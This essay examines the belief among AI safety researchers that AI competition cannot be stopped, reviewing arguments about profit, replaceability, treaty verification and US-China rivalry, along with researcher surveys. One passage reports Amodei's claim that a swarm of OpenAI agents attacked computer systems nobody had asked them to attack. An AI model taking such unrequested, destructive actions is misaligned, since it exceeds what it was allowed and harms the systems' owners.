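# How the belief that AI competition cannot be stopped shapes safety research

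## What it means to believe that AI development cannot be stopped

AI safety is the field of research and campaigning to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. Those that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, compete for customers and staff, and the United States and China compete over the same technology. Many people who work on AI safety have concluded that this rivalry will produce advanced AI whatever they do. That conclusion can be called fatalism about competition.

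The belief matters most when someone is deciding what to work on. A researcher who fears advanced AI and has perhaps ten years to give to the problem could join a frontier developer and make its current models safer. She could try to design a different kind of AI whose behaviour is easier to predict than that of today's models. She could build verification tools, which check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Or she could leave research and campaign for a halt.

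A safety researcher who thinks nothing can slow the race will see little point in campaigning for a slowdown or building tools to verify a treaty that nobody will sign. A new, safer design may take a decade, and by then somebody will have built AGI the existing way. Even if the design arrives in time, she expects companies to ignore it unless it meets the competitiveness requirement, which means it must cost little more and perform little worse than an unsafe system. That leaves working on today's models at a developer. If she instead thinks governments could delay AGI by twenty years, the new design has time to mature, verification tools may make a treaty possible, and work on today's models looks rather short-lived. Her fear of AI and her technical judgement are the same in both cases. Researchers and funders pursue a research agenda, or set of connected questions, for years and are slow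 to change it, so a wrong view of the race can misdirect a good part of a career.

### Four claims in one sentence

"AI cannot be stopped" can mean at least four things:

- Somebody will build AGI eventually.
- Somebody will build AGI soon, whatever anyone does.
- Unilateral restraint is useless: one developer or country that slows down while its rivals remain free to continue achieves nothing.
- Coordinated restraint is impossible: rivals will not slow down together, whether by agreement, law or shared norm.

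A person can accept any of these claims and reject the next, but they are easy to confuse in conversation because each can sound like a firmer wording of the one before.

Believing that people will eventually build AGI does not imply a view about when. The essay *Human agency at stake* defends the view that automation is inevitable in the history of humanity, but denies that this inevitability is what curtails human agency. Similarly, someone could be sure that people will build AGI one day and still think a treaty could delay it by a century, which would matter a good deal to those living in that century.

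A person can consistently expect AGI soon and still believe that one company's conduct matters. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, comes close to holding both views. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", and thought that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields might be only a year or two away. Yet he called voluntary safety measures by companies "a no-brainer". A single developer's restraint can change how carefully people build AGI even if it doesn't change when they build it. Later that year, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained how one company can influence others. Recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice.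 He also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is his account of his own company, and an outsider might count the cases differently.

A campaigner may well think unilateral restraint is useless and want a treaty for that reason. If one company's pause only sends its customers to its rivals, the remedy is to bind the rivals too. A person can also expect every treaty to fail without expecting AGI, because developers might fail to build it.

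Fatalism about competition is the claim that competition will bring AGI soon whatever anyone does. It requires both claims about restraint to be true, because if either kind of restraint worked, someone could keep AGI from coming soon. It often appears alongside replaceability, the claim that if one person or company declines a piece of work, another will do it anyway. The claim that AGI will arrive eventually is the easiest of the four to defend, but it does little to support fatalism.

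Two people who both call AGI inevitable may be predicting different kinds of systems, because definitions of AGI differ. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) sets out some of the companies' definitions. OpenAI's concerns systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", while Google's concerns the cognitive abilities of the human brain.

"Stopping" is no more precise, because it differs from slowing down, and views on slowing down can change quickly. In his January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and saw a path only to "a slight moderation". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized both phrases in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Eight months after that essay, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down. He wrote that AI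 had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his plan, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, without waiting for other companies. This would also let others verify any later promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, with government help, and democratic governments would seek what agreement they could with authoritarian ones.

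Mowshowitz had suspected in January that Amodei could not afford to be seen discussing a slowdown, so the essays may reflect a change in what he was willing to say more than in what he believed. Either way, a leading developer's public position on what competition allows changed within a year. That position was a judgement about people, and new events could change it.

### Pessimism, forecasts and enthusiasm

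Fatalism about competition is easy to confuse with pessimism about alignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, and a pessimist doubts that anyone will manage this in time. Pessimists think that work on safer models at a frontier developer is unlikely to succeed and that delay is very valuable, so they are drawn to campaigning. Fatalists about competition are drawn to working on safer models, because they believe a campaign for delay cannot succeed and there is nothing else left to work on.

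The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in alignment research, wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time. It had also become relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier development for a very long time. It continued technical research but made public communication and policy change a higher priority. In its fuller strategy update from January 2024, MIRI explained that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction, but saw "a glimmer of hope" in how seriously policymakers had begun to discuss the risk after the release of ChatGPT. If MIRI had also become more pessimistic about governments, its pessimism about alignment would have given it no reason to campaign.

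Some scholars use "fatalism" for both attitudes. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the present harms of AI. It calls MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic", but also acknowledges that MIRI sees a narrow window for intervention through international policy. The purpose of MIRI's text is to argue for that intervention. MIRI warns that disaster will follow unless governments act, whereas a fatalist about competition thinks that governments will not act, or that it would make no difference if they did.

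Predicting that AGI will arrive is different from believing that it cannot be stopped. Suppose two people each put the chance of AGI within fifteen years at about 91% (the figures are invented). One is a fatalist and would say 91% with or without a campaign for a treaty. The other thinks a treaty has a 10% chance of happening, and that AGI is 98% likely without one and 30% likely with one. Her overall forecast is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 30%, which is also about 91%. She has good reason to work on the treaty, because she thinks signing it would cut the chance of AGI by 68 percentage points. Fatalism is the belief that this reduction would be close to zero. Both people would give the same answer to a survey that asks only when AGI will arrive, so the results would not show which of them is a fatalist.

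The last related view is that the race is a good thing. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. These are mainly reasons not to want a pause. Only the first bears on whether a pause could happen, and only indirectly. Someone convinced by all three would still need a separate argument that a pause is infeasible.

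Andreessen goes much further than Amodei. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* treats faster technological progress as a moral imperative and regulators as an obstacle to it. But someone who attacks regulators presumably thinks they can slow progress, so this enthusiasm for the race is hard to reconcile with the belief that nobody can slow it, although the two views often appear together.

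### Technological determinism

Scholars have long used the term "technological determinism" for the idea that technology follows its own course. *The Effects of Technology and Innovation on Society* (2013) defines it as the view that technology is society's main driving force and decisively shapes its structure, values and history. On this view, technology develops through the logic of science alone, and society has little influence on it. The same paper observes that most scholarly approaches reject the doctrine but help it survive by studying only technology's effects on society.

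Critics usually reply that people make technology for purposes. Davis (2021) applies this to AI, arguing that human economic, political, personal or cultural agendas always drive a technology's development, and that corporate and futurist stories about AI leave those agendas out. The historian Leo Marx made the same point in a 2010 essay that Schneider quotes in *Shells and peripherals*: "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Rivalry is fiercest over weapons, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites Alex Roland's *War and Technology* for the argument that even the development of military technologies is not inevitable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar case about AI companies, arguing that technology follows money and that regulation changes where the money is.

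These replies weaken fatalism about competition less than one might expect. A fatalist can agree that people make every decision, that they do it for profit or national power, and that no law of science compels them, and still claim that each will decide to continue because they expect the others to. The general observation that humans are in charge doesn't address this claim, but Karpf's point about regulation does, because a rule that binds every competitor changes what each can expect the others to do.

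Some writing on AI expresses a purer form of determinism. Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy", published a post called "The future of AI is already written". Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, summarises its message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them". He rejects total determinism and argues that people can advance some technologies ahead of others. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is more sympathetic to the post and says he is a technodeterminist by most people's standards. But he distinguishes its claim that technology determines how societies turn out from its claim that a highly automated world will be very good. He says the post spends a paragraph and a half on the second claim and gives no argument for it.

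*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the longest account of how such ideas entered the debate. It traces the first published assertion of inevitability to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge predicted a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, and said he was surer of this outcome than of the technical route to it. He introduced competition into his argument only in a 1993 paper for NASA, where he added the human desire for advantage to two other mechanisms, the acceleration of technical progress and an explosion of intelligence. He argued that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first because they had so much to gain from them.

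Fisher and Severini then divide people who expect AI to transform society into "strong" believers, who consider the outcome certain, and "weak" believers, who consider it probable. Vinge is a strong believer, as is Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable". The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak believer, because he thinks the outcome depends on present trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. Fisher and Severini suspect that some certainty remains in his view. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied on surveys of experts, and roughly 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run.

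Fisher and Severini conclude that strong belief carries a heavy burden of proof, because it requires certainty that non-biological intelligence is possible, that the long-run patterns of history will hold, and that progress will stay exponential. Part of their argument is now dated. To show that progress might stall, they cited research from 2020 which found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years. But in September 2026 Amodei reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. This strengthens the case that AGI is feasible and near, but it leaves open whether governments or companies could slow its arrival, a political question that the three requirements hardly address.

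In a brief closing remark, Fisher and Severini write that if AGI becomes inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. The belief would then be self-fulfilling, because it would cause the actions that make it true. They infer this from Vinge's point about competition and do not test it.

Leach looked for the same belief among legislators in six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She analysed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses and sorted passages by theme. "AI is inevitable" was one of three understandings that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up, along with the ideas that AI will bring tremendous benefits and that American companies building it serve American values. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out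 of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the moment to a gold rush. Two witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter calling for a pause.

These remarks differ, although Leach treats them as a single logic of inevitability. Dally was talking about algorithms that anyone can already download, so his remark is weak evidence about future systems that only a few companies can afford to train. Blumenthal made a political forecast while chairing hearings on how to regulate the industry. Leach's study shows that the idea circulated in the Senate, but it gives representative examples and no counts, so it doesn't show how many people there held it.

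She is more convincing when she points out that the industry's testimony contradicts itself. Industry representatives called AI unstoppable but also warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. A witness could reconcile the two claims by saying that American rules would slow American companies while the technology advanced elsewhere. That would be a reason for the United States not to slow down alone, but it does not settle whether countries could slow down together.

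## The reasons given for thinking restraint is impossible

People who think nobody can slow AI down usually give several arguments. They may say that the profits are too large for anyone to give up, that refusing to do the work is pointless because someone else will do it, or that governments will never listen. They may also say that no inspector could detect research on better algorithms, or that China would take the lead. Each argument has a different weakness, so refuting one does not refute the others.

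*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) gave the fullest early challenge to these arguments from within the field. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and had spent months collecting people's reasons for not trying to slow it. Her main charge is that AI safety researchers apply a double standard. By her account, they spent a decade and a half working on how to design a perfectly good superhuman AI and considered that ambition reasonable, but thought it delusional to try to persuade people not to build dangerous AI. She says they tried harder at alignment because it was enormously difficult, yet used the same difficulty as a reason not to start on coordination.

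Grace offers this as an impression from her corner of a large community, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who has dismissed a slowdown without comparing its difficulty with that of the technical problem. The double standard may be defensible, because a small team can work on a technical problem without anyone's permission, whereas a slowdown needs the consent of people who may not share the team's fears. Joe Carlsmith (2026) gives a newer reason for treating the two differently in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. AI systems may soon do much of the alignment research, but automated labour probably helps restraint less, because restraint depends on the decisions of people and institutions. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.

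### The size of the prize

According to the argument from profit, advanced AI would be worth more than any earlier technology, and someone will always build a technology that valuable if it is feasible. On this view, rules can change who builds AI but can't prevent it from being built. Grace connects this argument to Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", according to which people will obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease. The conjecture gives no date and leaves open whether those efforts could cease.

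She replies by listing technologies that people slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, although she guesses that they had substantial economic value. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, recreational drugs and early genetic engineering, which biologists paused. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Perhaps her best example is genetic modification of humans, which could make a country more competitive. Hardly any country pursues it, and countries came to avoid it without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist there who edited the genes of babies.

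The bans are documented, but the economic values are Grace's guesses. Because she looked for technologies that people had slowed, the list cannot show how often that happens. It does refute the claim that people always pursue a valuable technology as fast as they can. Its relevance to AI is less clear, because few of the items offer both quick profits and military power. A country that modified human embryos today would wait twenty years for any advantage. Nuclear weapons, which are also on the list, offered an immediate advantage, and several states built them.

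Grace also gives the example of penicillin, which was developed late even though nobody was trying to slow it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. But penicillin was delayed because people neglected it, which they are not doing with AI.

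Another reply is that AI may be worth less to its developers than it appears. Grace points out that anyone who thinks misaligned AI would probably kill its makers should regard it as worthless to them. The argument from profit therefore works only if developers underestimate the danger or are willing to gamble. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that even safe AI gives the first company to build it little lasting advantage, since customers switch easily between models and developers change places on the leaderboards every month. They accept that there are strong arguments on the other side. Their point weakens the motive to be first more than the motive to take part, because a company that expects no lasting lead can still want the revenue.

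Grace also makes a "weak guess" that people who accept this argument treat any force greater than zero as if it were unlimited. If a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they call it worthless, and if AI is profitable, they assume no penalty could outweigh the profit. She admits that this diagnosis may be unfair. Even if it is, the profits are finite, so a tax, a liability rule or a prison sentence can change the calculation.

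### Someone else will do it

Replaceability is the argument that most directly affects a person choosing a job. Suppose a researcher turns down a post at a frontier developer, and the developer hires someone else who does the same work about as quickly and well. If her refusal has no other effect, it achieves nothing, and it may make matters worse if her replacement cares less about safety.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, applied the same reasoning to companies. In a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world "a year(?) later". Grace thinks a year's delay would be worth a good deal, because safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can turn within weeks, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread. She also suspects that regulation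 and public distaste usually delay technologies by much more than a year or two.

A replacement is also seldom exactly as good as the person who refused the job. If the developer's preferred candidate would speed up a project by six months and the runner-up by five, her refusal still delays the project by one month. Someone who argues that refusing is useless because another person would take the job should also consider that replacement when she estimates the value of accepting. If the other applicant would do the safety work almost as well, accepting adds only the difference between their contributions. Grace likewise suspects that people overrate the benefit of having someone with their own values in a job, although she'd still "pay a lot to be in the room".

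Refusing to take part can have effects even if someone else steps in. Amodei gives the example of recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Carlsmith lists further reasons for a company to drop out of the race even when others will carry on. Dropping out might slightly reduce the pressure on its rivals, and the company could put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use. It might also refuse to be the one that risks destroying humanity, whatever others do. He accepts the main drawback, that the companies still racing remain as dangerous as before.

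### Persuading governments, and the reluctance to try

Some researchers doubt that governments could ever be allies. They think the case for taking AI risk seriously is so subtle that even professors reject it, so they see little hope of persuading legislators, voters or foreign leaders. They also think regulators understand AI too poorly to write good rules. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quotes, expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases.

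Grace has stronger evidence for some of her answers than for others. She cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, which means many experts already took the risk seriously. Her evidence about the public comes mostly from conversations with strangers, including a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago, who needed little convincing. She guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown, but admits she has little evidence for this.

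She argues that ignorant regulators slow things down every day without meaning to, and that slowing an industry takes much less understanding than speeding it up. This is plausible for a broad slowdown, but less reassuring if badly aimed rules burden harmless uses of AI while a dangerous project continues. Carlsmith worries that a botched attempt at restraint could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

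Carlsmith thinks political will could change greatly as AI starts to transform people's lives. He borrows Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The example shows what governments can do once they are convinced of a danger. But the Allies faced an enemy who was already attacking, and the danger from AI is easier to dispute.

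Recent events count somewhat against hopelessness about restraint. When a reporter asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Ten weeks later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). A vague promise of guardrails doesn't slow anything, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that leaders will never take up the subject.

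Grace suspects that many safety researchers avoid the idea of a slowdown for reasons that have little to do with whether it would work. They have friends at AI companies and feel that campaigning would betray them. Opposing other people's projects is unpleasant. Figuring out how minds work well enough to build one is fascinating, and it is hard to feel that they shouldn't take part. Some hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to extend their own lives, and some dislike sounding like Luddites.

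Grace introduces these as motives that came up at least once in conversation or that "seem to be going on", so most of them are impressions. The concern about friendships has some written support, since the blogger Scott Alexander had listed it among the reasons to dislike the idea, and Byrnes warned that AI researchers would come to see safety researchers as enemies. Nobody in this exchange measured how many people these motives influence. A measurement wouldn't show whether restraint is possible anyway, since a person can hate conflict and still be right that a campaign would fail. Grace's better reply is that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so asking them to be careful need not be hostile. If it would still damage friendships, people outside the AI safety community could do the campaigning.

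### What inspectors can and cannot see

The technical argument for fatalism is harder to answer. Governments can control computing power fairly well, but the algorithms that turn it into a capable system are harder to control. As Carlsmith explains, advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, and the largest training runs need data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors can visit these data centres, and a government could attack one if an agreement collapsed. Research on algorithms needs far less equipment and is much easier to hide. As algorithms improve, a secret project can do more with the chips that inspectors have missed.

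Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer stops, and a secret project with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power keeps improving its algorithms at that rate, the project catches up after 8 × log₂(1/*f*) months. That is a little over two years with 10% of the leader's computing power, and about four and a half years with 1%. The halving time is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, so the project with 1% could need anywhere from under three years to nearly eight.

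A real pause could last longer than this. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so limits on chips would slow progress on algorithms too. Governments could also lower the permitted amount of computing power every year to offset the improvements. But AI now speeds up AI research, as Amodei reported in September, and the halving time may already be shorter than it was in 2024. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but probably not for decades.

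The fatalist is largely right that nobody can monitor algorithms, so restraint would be temporary, but it may still be worth having. Carlsmith offers a rough test, using illustrative figures and assuming that safe superintelligence would remove other dangers. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive now relative to future generations. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve this.

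A halt to AI development is also easier to design than a process for restarting it. Under a simple halt, an inspector only has to check that nobody exceeds the limit. To approve the next step, which Carlsmith calls "green-lighting", someone has to judge whether a new system is safe, and that may require access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Within one country, a regulator could examine an AI system and keep its secrets from competitors, much as American regulators certify aircraft and drugs without making them. Rival powers have no inspector whom both sides trust. The United States would assume that anything it showed to an international body would soon reach China and help any secret project there. If the countries shared everything, the leader would give up its lead. They could agree to a halt without any procedure for approval, but Carlsmith expects fewer governments to accept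 a halt with no way to end it.

The obvious solutions have dangers of their own. Merging countries' work into one international project, or letting one country enforce the limits by military superiority, would concentrate control over a very powerful technology. Carlsmith writes that the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself". Restraint could also favour authoritarian states if democracies regulate themselves and those states don't, or if a pause gives those states time to catch up. Carlsmith notes that unrestrained development can concentrate power too. The dangers of restraint are mainly reasons to be wary of it, but they also make it less likely, because governments that foresee them may refuse to sign an agreement.

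Carlsmith therefore supports serious efforts at restraint but rejects the view that safety researchers should give up alignment work and campaign only for a ban. That position is compatible with his employer's business, which readers may want to bear in mind. He also wants the law to forbid risky AI development until a neutral body has certified that it meets clear safety standards, which he says is "vastly more" than companies must do now.

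### The rival who will not slow down

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears about AI safety. People tell him that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does. They conclude that America can't slow down, because China won't. Thompson adds that they often begin by saying they are not experts on China.

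The first reason given is that America can't slow down unless China does. This assumes that China would keep its pace without an American leader to follow. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because AI knowledge spreads quickly and each advance shows competitors what is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but rivals could see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If Chinese developers depend on American discoveries in this way, an American slowdown would slow them too, at least until they caught up.

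The claim also assumes that each side gains by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith's example shows that this depends on the risks. Suppose you think the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have reason to rush too, since you would be somewhat safer and would prefer to win. If the rival is going to hold back, you would probably hold back too, since rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Grace had made a similar point with simpler games. Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush in either case. Much therefore depends on what China's leaders believe and intend.

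American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article that draws on a forthcoming academic paper. That year the Chinese government announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

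People who feared AGI also promoted the race. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, and one of the officials behind the policy had studied existential risk at Oxford. Transformer also names two research organisations that seem to have shaped the administration's thinking, CSET and RAND, both of which received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the wider literature and found that officials and commentators justify the Cold War comparison mainly by treating AI as a matter of national security. The history shows who gained from talk of a race, but a claim can be true even if companies profit from it.

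There is good evidence that the Chinese government has different priorities. Its main AI plan, called AI+, concerns the use of AI across industry and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and Transformer found no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power for such a project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China did not appear to be racing toward AGI and was willing to cooperate on risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article, so the two sources are not independent. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, and VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials intent on widespread use of AI that they can monitor and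 steer.

But the rivalry can be real even if Beijing has never made AGI a national goal, as long as capable Chinese companies want to build it and the state helps them. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that he was committed to building AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* reports that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. It also describes a system in which the state builds computing centres and funds research while companies turn breakthroughs into products. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* attributes the goal of AGI to the national government as well. A 2026 article in The Wire China argues that observers had mistaken Beijing's interest in economic uses for a lack of interest in frontier AI, and cites two advanced Chinese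 models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, as evidence.

The most worrying reason comes from Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed. He says Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American work on alignment and security. If American companies paused alone, Chinese companies might catch up and then continue with less safety work. China has much less computing power, which would slow them, but this is still a serious objection to unilateral restraint.

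Some of the disagreement about China comes from different understandings of the word AGI. Zilan Qian, who also wrote ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, says Chinese researchers tend to imagine it emerging gradually through robots that learn from the physical world. She warns that Chinese laboratories might already be taking what Americans would consider early steps toward AGI without calling them that. The term's absence from official plans is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that China is not pursuing AGI.

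Official language in China has also begun to change. In September 2026 Beijing dismissed American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). But on 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article warning that AI might pursue aims contrary to what people expect and endanger humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers take it as the journal's own opinion. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely.

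Diplomacy has made some progress too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in August that the prospects for diplomacy had improved since Trump and Xi discussed AI in May, and the promise of joint guardrails followed in November. Grace had pointed out in 2022 that if fear of China was all that kept the United States from slowing down, China was well placed to propose that both do so. The evidence so far suggests that China won't slow down alone, but there is much less evidence about how Beijing would respond to an American offer to slow down together.

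## How many researchers hold the belief

Essays and Senate hearings show that arguments for fatalism circulate, but not how many researchers accept them. Surveys come closer to measuring this, but survey questions have mostly been about whether AGI is inevitable or whether respondents would like AI to slow down, and neither answer is enough to identify a fatalist.

### AI researchers in general

The largest survey to raise the subject comes from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Of the respondents, 51% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI "is inevitable", 24% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 25% chose neither. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), listed "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research" among its main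 findings.

The statement is only that somebody will build AGI eventually. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the question gave no timeline, so people who have high hopes for a treaty could agree with it. Disagreement is just as ambiguous, because respondents might think that governments will prevent AGI or that nobody knows how to build it. Technical doubts were probably common. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a smaller poll in which 76% of 475 respondents from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so fewer might say so today.

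The UCL team also chose not to define AGI, because researchers disagree about its definition, and warned that the answers depend on what each respondent took the term to mean.

The low response rate is another reason for caution. The team emailed a random 99,516 of the 165,226 people it identified as having posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. The published response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis used 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Low rates are normal in surveys of this kind, but they leave a lot of room for bias. If people who consider AGI inevitable were one and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else, a true share of 40% would appear as 50%. The sample also leans towards universities and research organisations, which employed 77% of respondents, and the survey was available only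 in English.

Respondents who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Among all respondents, about four in ten opposed developing it that fast and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the biggest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

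The survey can't show that believing in inevitability makes people want to hurry. People who hope for AGI may find it easier to believe that it is coming, and people who work on the fastest-moving systems might acquire both attitudes from their work. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which could raise agreement with both items. O'Donovan and colleagues caution that their test of the differences in worries does not establish cause.

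Very few of these respondents resemble a safety researcher who dreads AGI and thinks nobody can stop it. Even among those who considered AGI inevitable, only about one in twenty named existential risk or alignment as their main worry. The survey therefore provides some evidence about the profession that safety researchers belong to or work alongside, but little about safety researchers themselves.

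### What safety researchers want

The most useful survey of alignment researchers is more than two years old. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, ran it in 2024 and recruited about 125 researchers, almost all through posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that more than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development," and elsewhere they put the figure at roughly two-thirds.

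The respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. But most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response, which may have attracted people who already felt attached to the community. Anyone who saw the post could volunteer, so the survey has no meaningful response rate.

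The statement also doesn't specify who would pause. A respondent who supports a treaty between the United States and China but opposes a pause by one American company could still agree with it. An informal LessWrong poll, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, distinguished between coordinated and unilateral pauses. Support was strongest for pausing AI immediately if every country did so, and near zero for a pause by one country. Only about 30 people voted, and nobody checked whether they were researchers. The forum displays the difference between votes for and against, so the near-zero result might also mean that they cancelled out. Still, the contrast suggests that some people who want a pause want only a coordinated one.

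Those voters strongly opposed never building AGI, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar preference for delay. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, about 10%. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked when "we should" build it, with choices ranging from never to as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while preferences in industry varied more.

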